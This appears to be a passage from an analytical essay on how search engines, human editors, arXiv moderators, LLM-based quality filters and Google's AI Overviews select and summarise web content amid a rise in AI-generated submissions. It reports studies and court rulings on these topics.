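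Magazines were the most common kind of newcomer among the 30 most frequent sites in Google's product results. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that adding a poor review section to a respected publication is profitable. On Bing, most of the AI-written sites that reached the results had web addresses older than ChatGPT. Both findings also suggest that search engines do not rank pages mainly by their text.

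Graphite did not match the AI and human articles by the age of their sites or the number of links to them, so its comparison cannot show which of the two readings is right. A better test would compare new sites by careful human writers with equally new AI-written ones. If the human sites rose faster, ranking would reflect something about the pages themselves. Until somebody runs that test, the second reading explains more of the evidence, although the harm to good new sites remains an inference.

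In *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery*, Southern (2026) reported a warning from Google's John Mueller that old mass-produced pages may continue to affect how Google's systems assess a site, and that showing the site's value again takes time and effort. A new site doesn't have this problem, but it has to show its value while few people can find it.

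## Human editors and moderators facing AI-generated submissions

Search engines favour sites that already have a reputation, so someone looking for good new writing may do better to ask a person. The best argument for this is that fluent writing is no longer a clue to quality, so pages need close reading, and one person can do that reading for everyone who trusts them. If a newsletter editor reads for ten hours a week and recommends five articles to 2,000 subscribers, the subscribers would need 20,000 hours a week to do the same reading themselves.

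Growth in the number of pages does newsletter editors little harm because they can ignore nearly everything, whereas Yahoo's surfers had to deal with whatever site owners sent them. Editors who sign their recommendations also have a reason to check them, since they lose readers if they recommend rubbish.

### Link lists, newsletters and vouching

A blogroll is a blogger's list of other blogs worth reading, and a webring joins sites on one subject in a loop of links. Both are returning because bloggers see the value of sending readers to good sites, according to the machine learning engineer van Stegeren in *Modeling trust on the AI-slop web* (2026). The journalism lecturer Tinworth made a similar case for newsletters in *Why we need new gatekeepers to counter AI slop* (2024). Tinworth expected a handful of global news brands to survive alongside many specialists chosen and supported by their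 readers.

Both accounts show that some experienced web users want this revival and are working on it, but neither writer counts readers, so it is unclear how many others have joined them. Tinworth thought the hard part was helping readers find the curators, a problem Evans had already seen with short lists, and the only solution Tinworth could suggest was personal recommendation. Much of this recommending now happens in closed WhatsApp and Discord groups, where search engines cannot crawl or count the links.

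Some search tools let readers apply their own choices to a large index. Kagi, a subscription search engine without advertising, lets users raise or lower particular domains in their results and keeps a hand-picked collection of personal sites called Small Web. Marginalia, a small independent search engine, favours text-heavy, non-commercial sites. Van Stegeren tried Kagi but trusts hundreds of domains, which is too many to enter by hand. Adjusting results by domain also works poorly where many writers share one, because raising Substack to favour one newsletter would raise the bad ones too.

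Van Stegeren is therefore building a search engine that starts from a few trusted bloggers and follows their links. The idea comes from the "web of trust" in cryptography, in which people sign one another's digital keys to confirm who owns them. If Ann has signed Ben's key and Ben has signed Cara's, Ann has some reason to accept Cara's key without having met her. In Van Stegeren's version, a blogroll entry replaces the signature. Few people outside information security ever signed keys, because the software was too difficult, but bloggers already link to other blogs.

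If a reader trusts 20 bloggers and each lists 30 sites, the reader reaches 600 sites. If each of those lists 30 more, the next step reaches 18,000, less any duplicates. Trust weakens with each step. If 95 percent of the entries on a good site's list deserve their place, about 90 percent of the sites two steps away do, and 86 percent of those three steps away.

This is close to TrustRank, except that readers choose their own seeds. Advogato, an early community site built by the security researcher Raph Levien, used a related method to decide which members to trust. In Levien's method, the number of fake accounts that get in depends on how many honest members mistakenly vouch for one, not on how many fakes an attacker creates. Van Stegeren admits that a link is weaker evidence than a signature, since bloggers also link to things they dislike.

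### Sites that accept submissions from anyone

The argument for human selection is weaker for sites that let anyone contribute, because their editors cannot ignore what people submit. Digg, where users post links and vote on them, was a popular source of news in the 2000s. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought the brand back in 2025. The new site opened to the public on January 14, 2026, and closed on March 14, according to TechSpot.

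In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers quickly noticed that links from Digg still carried weight with Google. Within hours the site was dealing with automated accounts. Digg was especially exposed because it selected stories by user votes, so automated accounts could influence the selection by voting.

Bots were not the only cause of Digg's shutdown. disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026) quotes the company as saying it underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already use. Digg also announced that it had not found the right "product-market fit", according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down*. A company laying off staff has a reason to stress outside causes. Digg is good evidence that automated accounts arrive fast, but weaker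 evidence that they can shut down a site people want to use.

Wikipedia's procedure for deleting an article took far longer than generating one. Deletion normally requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. In August 2025 the editors agreed to let administrators immediately delete AI-generated articles that plainly nobody had checked. Typical signs are a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text, or references to works that do not exist. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that fast generation of bogus articles was a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

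Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* describes a separate guideline against generating new articles from scratch with a language model. *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* sets out another rule. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one. This saves a great deal of time, but it also removes any good edits among the bad.

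The forum LessWrong, whose members write long posts about reasoning and AI, first tried to make members spend time on the AI text they posted. Its 2025 rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text and asked established members to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, though nobody could check whether they had. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced the rules fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else.

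LessWrong's 2026 replacement policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially rewrote into a marked block. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. The moderators extended this check to established members and lowered the score that triggers rejection.

The moderators ban AI-generated posts mainly because readers treat a post as testimony. Readers take "I was surprised by this" as a report that somebody was surprised. If a model wrote the sentence, perhaps nobody was, and an author asked to defend a claim may find that they never believed it. The rule therefore applies even to AI posts that are well written and accurate.

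Some respected members objected, including the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts, has a model turn them into prose and then edits the result. He feared having to label several popular posts in a way that readers associate with poor work. Moderators replied that light editing was fine and that the detector had scored those posts at zero. In practice, the forum seems to enforce a narrower rule than its written one, aimed at text that still reads as if a model wrote it.

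### Minutes for each paper

ArXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has published enough figures to repeat the calculation made for Yahoo's surfers, this time for arXiv's moderators. These volunteer experts check that each submission is in the right category and is a plausible piece of research. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who finds a paper acceptable does nothing, and the paper goes online.

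Physics Today reports that there are about 300 moderators, and that a former moderator spent about 30 seconds on each paper and at most half an hour a day. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives 40,363 submissions for September 2026. The 2023 figures come from arXiv's *Annual Report 2023*. The table assumes that every moderator works the full half hour, five days a week.

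| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions a week | 4,000 | 9,400 |
| Moderators | 205 | about 300 |
| Moderators' hours a week | 513 | 750 |
| Minutes per submission | 7.7 | 4.8 |

The number of moderators rose by almost half, but submissions more than doubled. That leaves moderators 4.8 minutes for each paper, which is near the low end of the 4.2 to 8.4 minutes that Yahoo's surfers had in 1998 but nearly ten times the former moderator's 30 seconds. If such a quick look were enough, the volunteers could check every submission in about 80 combined hours a week.

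Yet arXiv's moderators cannot keep up, partly because workloads differ greatly between subjects, which the average does not show. In 2023 the 205 moderators covered 153 categories. Submissions to the AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), and moderators in other subjects, such as astronomy, can do little to help even when they have time.

Doubtful papers also create work after the first look, such as second opinions, appeals and letters from authors. ArXiv's staff handled just over 3,000 support tickets in October 2023, or about 15 for every 100 submissions. In September 2026 there were almost 9,000, or 22 for every 100. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the number of papers held for further review has risen faster than the number rejected.

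A quick look no longer separates good papers from bad ones. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that polished prose had stopped being a sign of good work. engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering papers, noticed the change in mid-2025, and its *wrap of 2025* (2025) described AI-written papers that were "coherent enough to pass a casual glance". The number of papers engrXiv posted rose from about 640 to nearly 1,200 in a year, which it attributed partly to AI spam and partly to being better known.

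Suppose a moderator can still clear most papers in 30 seconds but needs 20 minutes to judge a doubtful one. If 10 percent are doubtful, the average is 2.5 minutes per paper, well within the 4.8 available. At 22 percent, the volunteers' time is fully used. At 30 percent, they would need about 1,000 hours a week instead of 750, even if the total number of papers stayed the same.

Reviewers can run short of time or lose a quick way to tell good work from bad. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a case of only the first problem, in which a journal returned Turner's paper unread because submissions had risen sharply and it did not have enough reviewers. More reviewers or fewer submissions would solve that problem, but they would help much less with the second unless reviewers also spent longer reading each submission.

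Instead of reading each submission for longer, editors can look for another quick warning sign, and the best one at present is a reference to a paper that does not exist. According to Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025*, the journal rejected 9 percent of that year's submissions because of such references. Among published biomedical papers, the share with at least one fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to a study reported by The Next Web.

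Even the higher rate is under 0.4 percent, far below any likely share of papers written with AI. Authors can also have software check their references before submitting, so the test mostly catches careless authors. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools are useful only briefly because the models improve and authors adapt. Testing and installing each new tool also takes staff time.

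### Raising the cost of submitting

If reviewers cannot work faster, a site can make submitting more expensive. ArXiv did this four times in a year, as Gault (2026) recounts.

| Date | Rule | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and opinion papers in computer science need prior peer review | Authors with nowhere else to post early work |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Newcomers without contacts |
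| May 2026 | One-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output | Careless authors, sometimes with their co-authors |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month for each submitter | Prolific authors, and people whose papers moderators reject |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first rule in response to the hundreds of review articles that computer scientists were submitting every month. These articles summarise other people's work, which a language model can do easily. The rule is harder on some authors than others. The Stanford Digital Repository soon reminded Stanford's computer scientists that they could post the same papers there immediately, an option that independent scholars don't have.

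The suspension does not harm careful authors, and moderators can impose it only with indisputable evidence, such as invented references or a leftover chatbot instruction to fill in the real numbers. Few offenders leave such evidence, which may be why Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes doubts about whether the suspension can work.

The monthly limit directly addresses the volume of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and using up the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

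But Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month. That was 4 percent more than in September, compared with typical growth of about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. If everybody kept to the limit, at least 21,000 people submitted papers that month, so much of the volume comes from people who send only one or two. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, and the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would share the submissions among their members, which people who work alone cannot do.

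Avasthi, who used the language model Claude to organise the argument and then revised it, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to the hours volunteers can spare. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. The objection is fair, but moderators' limited time already slowed publication before October, delaying careful and careless authors alike. Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

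SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that this was to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. The restriction also meant that researchers doing sound work on AI models had to go elsewhere.

A submission fee would discourage bulk submissions without requiring anyone to judge the work. At $20 a paper, submitting a hundred papers would cost $2,000. But a $20 fee is a much greater burden for a student in a poor country than for a well-funded laboratory. Spammers will also pay if they expect to earn more than the fee, as site owners did when Yahoo charged to review sites for its directory. Admitting people only by invitation is free for them and lets moderators trace a spammer to the member who invited them, but it excludes anyone who does not know a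 member.

### People nobody has vouched for

Endorsements, invitations and blogrolls all favour people whom somebody already knows. According to Scientific American, arXiv introduced endorsement to keep out papers such as those claiming to have proved Einstein wrong. Endorsement also keeps out a capable physicist with no academic contacts, while a weak doctoral student can ask a supervisor. In a network of blogrolls, a good writer nobody links to is as hard to find as a spammer. In 1998, an editor at Yahoo or the Open Directory might have judged the same writer's site on its merits.

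Supporters of vouching can reply that it does not require friendship. A blogger can link to a stranger after reading one good post, and an arXiv author with enough papers in a field can endorse someone they have never met. Open systems such as Google's search also favour people who are already known, and a newcomer's arXiv paper, posted alongside 40,000 others that month, gets few readers unless somebody recommends it.

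This reply correctly describes what people are free to do but is too hopeful about whether they will do it. Endorsing a student takes a professor almost no effort. Endorsing a stranger responsibly means reading the paper closely, which takes the time that moderators lack, and risks embarrassment if a model turns out to have written it. As AI makes requests from strangers more common, established authors have more reason to ignore them all. ArXiv could test this by checking whether it has posted fewer papers since January 2026 by first-time authors without university positions.

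A site could also reserve some of its reviewers' time for contributors they don't know. ArXiv's moderators might give 750 hours a week, and a tenth of that would let them spend 20 minutes on each of 225 papers by people without an endorsement. If more than 225 arrived, the moderators could choose which ones to review at random.

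## Language models as classifiers, filters and answerers

ArXiv's moderators are short of time to read, and language models can read text quickly. Search engines displaced the directories by counting words and links, without reading pages as an editor would. A language model can apply a written list of criteria to a whole page and produce a score, a category or a short description. If the results are good enough, automation could displace human editors a second time, by doing their own work on every page of the web.

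### Sorting pages into Yahoo's categories

In 1997, Chekuri, Goldwasser and colleagues tried to automate Yahoo's sorting of web pages by subject. *Web Search Using Automatic Classification* gives the example of someone who wants to know how much a jaguar weighs. AltaVista found about 900 pages for "jaguar" and "weight", but the first to answer the question was number 41, and many of the others were about cars, a games console or a football team. Limiting the results to zoology would remove most of these, but that required a subject label for every page in the index.

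Researchers counted how often each word appeared in 2,000 pages from each of 20 broad Yahoo categories. To classify a new page, their program compared its word frequencies with those of each category and ranked the categories by similarity. In a test on 500 new pages from each category, the program ranked Yahoo's own choice first for more than 50 percent of the pages, in the top three for more than 80 percent and in the top five for more than 90 percent. Random guessing would have scored 5, 15 and 25 percent. Some of the misses were debatable because categories such as Society and Recreation overlapped.

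The program's most distinctive word for Science was "maui" because Yahoo's staff had filed a page about Maui's weather under ecology, and the page's owner had added "maui golf real estate" 627 times at the bottom. Up to 1,000 of the 40,000 training pages used similar tricks, but they did little harm to the overall results.

The method had more serious limits. It sorted pages into 20 categories, while Yahoo had about 20,000, and it learned those 20 from pages that Yahoo's staff had already filed. Word frequencies also indicate a page's topic but not its quality.

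### Large models label, small models sort

The current method uses examples from a large language model instead of from editors. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used it in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) to choose text for training other language models. They started with FineWeb, a cleaned collection of pages from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which contains 15 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

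First, they wrote criteria for scoring a page's educational value from 0 to 5 and had the large model Llama 3 apply them to 460,000 random pages. The instructions specified school-level material so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these pages to predict Llama's scores, and tested it on the other 50,000. They counted a page as educational if it scored at least 3. Measured against Llama's scores, the small model achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82 percent.

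Finally, they ran the small model on the whole collection, which took 6,000 hours of processing on H100 chips, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original. A language model trained on a sample of it scored 37 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam and 57 percent on a school science test, compared with 33 and 46 percent for one trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. The filter was therefore selecting useful pages, at least for training models. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model trained partly on it.

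In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to sort pages by subject. They drew their categories partly from Curlie, the successor to the Open Directory launched by its editors, and reduced them to 24 topics and 24 formats. Their system, WebOrganizer, gives every page one topic and one format, so a pancake recipe goes under the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. This is a simple version of the faceted classification that Merholz had recommended in reply to Shirky.

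A small version of Llama labelled a million pages, and a larger version with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) labelled 80,000 more. Two classifiers with 140 million parameters each learned from these labels, then sorted a collection of 200 billion tokens. They agreed with the larger Llama model on 93.5 percent of test pages for topic and 91.8 percent for format.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 50 percent from 1997 because they measure agreement with a model instead of with Yahoo's staff. They also leave out pages on which the large model was less than 75 percent confident, which were 14 percent of pages for topic and 21 percent for format.

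People now do much less of the work. The 1997 program learned from 40,000 pages that Yahoo's staff had filed by hand. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), which adapted the FineWeb-Edu method to Romanian, used 50 hand-labelled Romanian pages and 50 translated pages to choose which large model should label the rest.

### The cost of a million pages

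Scoring pages for FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 chip-hours, or 2.5 billion tokens per chip-hour. At that rate, one chip can score a million pages of 1,000 tokens each in 24 minutes, which costs about $1 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. Using a large model for every page would cost $2,000 per million pages, if each page and its instructions come to 2,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million tokens.

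The table compares this with human readers paid $20 an hour. The first row uses the 8.4 minutes that Yahoo's surfers had for each submission in 1998, and the second row uses the 30 seconds that a former arXiv moderator spent on each paper. The wage, rent and model price are assumptions.

| Method | Time for a million pages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, 8.4 minutes a page | 140,000 hours | $2,800,000 |
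| People, 30 seconds a page | 8,300 hours | $167,000 |
| Large model | | $2,000 |
| Small model | 24 minutes on one chip | $1 |

The 140,000 hours in the first row would take all 70 surfers a full year. The small model also needs labels from a large model, a one-time cost of about $920 for 460,000 pages. Even at ten times the price, the large model would cost far less than paying people to spend 30 seconds on each page.

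Yahoo's surfers also wrote descriptions and placed pages in its category tree, but a large model could write a one-line description of each page for a few hundred dollars more.

At these prices, a directory could afford to list individual pages and keep its listings up to date. A small model could rescore all 1.2 million of Yahoo's 1998 listings every day for less than $2, not counting the cost of downloading them.

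Because language models can read pages cheaply, they also ease the trade-off between precision and recall. In the earlier example, a broad search returned 1,000 pages, 80 of them relevant. No reader would check all 1,000, but a large model could for about $2. If it kept 90 percent of the relevant pages and 2 percent of the others, the reader would get about 90 pages, 72 of them relevant. Precision would be 80 percent, the same as for the narrow search, but recall would rise from 16 percent to 72 percent.

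A language model can also attempt Singhal's 23 questions directly, such as whether a reader would trust an article.

### What the scores reward

A filter meant to select educational pages can also reward their style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information the same. The pages' average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across FineWeb-Edu and two similar filters, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted, which is a large increase for a filter that normally keeps about 9 percent of the text.

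They also asked people to score 100 pages using the same criteria as Llama, with three people rating each page. The people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower, so the leniency began with the large model whose labels the small one had copied. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting.

A filter may also favour text that resembles a language model's own. The rewriting experiment cannot show whether this happens, because a model wrote every Wikipedia-style page, and the filters may have scored those pages higher for either their style or their machine phrasing. Another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, has the bias built in, since its developers trained it to recognise text resembling a collection that consisted mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Training on examples that match in style is the remedy for search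 programs with a similar preference. It should work for quality filters too, but someone has to test for the bias first.

Wettig and colleagues found that "quality" depends on the purpose. The mixture of pages that best prepared a model for the multiple-choice exam was heavy on science and academic writing. The best mixture for a test of everyday common sense had more pages about hobbies, home and fashion, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu did slightly worse on that test than models trained on unfiltered text. When they copied FineWeb-Edu's mixture of topics and formats but drew the pages within each at random, they reproduced 84 percent of the filter's average gain.

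Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore came from choosing the right kinds of page, whereas a newsletter editor has to find the best page of a given kind. A larger model with better criteria might be able to do that, and the costs in the table are low enough to make one affordable. But these results come from tests of language models, so they do not show that people would prefer the selected pages.

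### Answer engines

An answer engine retrieves pages in response to a query, and a language model writes a reply from them. This meets Simon's condition for saving attention, because the system takes in far more information than it gives out. The most widely used example is Google's AI Overviews, which appear with ordinary search results and link to sources. Google has reported that AI Overviews have more than two billion users.

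*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found an AI overview on about 18 percent of searches. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1 percent of visits to those pages with one. A 2025 Pew Research Center study gives the same figures. The overviews may not have caused the difference in clicks, because Google tends to show them for questions with a quick answer, and people may be less likely to click on a result for those questions anyway.

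An experiment has since separated the two explanations. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 unpaid results per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61. That is a fall of 38 percent. According to PPC Land, a later revision put the fall at 39.8 percent. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches did not change.

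Overviews appeared on 42 percent of searches in the experiment. If people would otherwise have clicked equally often on every kind of search, the overviews removed about 16 percent of all unpaid clicks. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions and found a similar loss, about 15 percent of traffic.

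The experiment is also evidence against the claim that readers want machines to answer for them. People who lost the overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Many of them dropped out, and others installed extensions to get around it. All participants used Chrome on a computer, so the results may differ on phones, where opening several pages is more trouble.

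### Sources and errors

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google in March and April 2026. AI Overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. Nearly 30 percent of the sites cited in the overviews were not on the first page of ordinary results, so Google was choosing sources for overviews partly by a different method from its usual ranking. The cited sites had higher credibility ratings on average than those on the first page.

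Unsupported claims were about as common in overviews with good sources as in those with poor ones. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages contradicted 4.1 percent of the claims and did not mention another 7.0 percent, though the researchers' software may have failed to retrieve some of the supporting text. If the claims came from all of the roughly 7,600 overviews, an average overview made 13 claims, one or two of them unsupported.

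In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled on false claims in a Google AI overview. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a German publisher's name with the word for "scam", and the overview for that search began by confirming the accusation. It described subscription traps and changes of name, then advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies that the overview mentioned. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and ordered Google to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

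In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that search engines need not check the pages they list, partly because nobody could make sense of the internet's "flood of data" without them. The Munich judges found that an overview does not need the same protection, because a list of links already makes the flood manageable and the overview is a convenience. Google argued that users know they should check the links. The judges disagreed, saying that people can read an overview as a complete statement and that it would be much less useful if they had to check every link.

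The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). A few days later, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark case about overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those overviews stayed close to the search results and linked a source for each statement. The two rulings are compatible if a company becomes responsible for a summary once the summary goes beyond its sources.

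Liability would give Google the same reason to be careful that a newsletter editor already has. It would not necessarily make overviews impossible, because the Munich judges left open whether the duty to check begins only when somebody complains. In this case, the publishers had complained twice, and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources.

### What readers no longer see

A reader who gets a finished answer cannot see which pages the program left out. Defenders of answer engines can reply that every earlier method also hid things, and that the ordinary links still appear below the overview.

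Ten links to pages that disagree show readers the disagreement, but a summary can merge them into one confidently worded paragraph. Google also does not publish its rules for when to show an AI Overview, and Xu and colleagues found overviews much less often on politically sensitive subjects. An answer engine could reduce the problem by listing the main sources it rejected and why, which a model could do with little computation. However, readers who seldom open the cited sources might not look at the rejected ones either.

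### Pages written for the machine

Site owners will write pages that suit whichever program selects them, as the owner of the Maui page did. Restyling a page can get it past FineWeb-Edu's filter without adding information, and a language model can restyle a million pages for about what it costs another to read them. In response, companies can retrain a filter and combine it with evidence that a page's owner does not control, such as its distance from a seed set of trusted sites. The credibility of the sites cited in AI Overviews suggests that this works fairly well so far.

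The reply weakens the case for automation. If the program has to rely on a site's reputation, reading the page has not replaced the older signals, and a good new site is still hard to find. The program also cannot tell from the page alone whether a reviewer ever wore the headphones, or whether a tax adviser holds the licence that Steven Kassel required in the Open Directory. A model that can search the web could look for the licence in a public register, but it could not check a claim that left no record, and a human editor would often have the same difficulty.

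### Who keeps writing

Answer engines depend on pages that other people write, but they reduce visits to those pages. At least half of the pages that overviews cited carried advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic, and a survey of large publishers whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent in eight weeks. The blog is an extreme case, and the survey cannot separate the effect of overviews from other causes, but the randomised experiment is strong evidence that overviews reduce visits.

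Fewer visitors could also mean fewer of the links that search engines rely on, because a reader who stops at the overview never finds the page they might have linked to on a blog.

Some writers would carry on regardless, because Wikipedia's volunteers are unpaid, companies publish to sell their products, and academics publish to advance their careers. The writers most at risk are those who live on advertising, including many reporters and independent reviewers, whose work a model cannot replace by summarising what already exists. Google could afford to pay them, since overviews did not reduce clicks on its own advertisements.

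British competition officials have suggested letting publishers opt out of AI summaries. Publishers would gain some bargaining power if many opted out together. A publisher that opted out alone would lose its citation, and Google could often write the same answer from another site.
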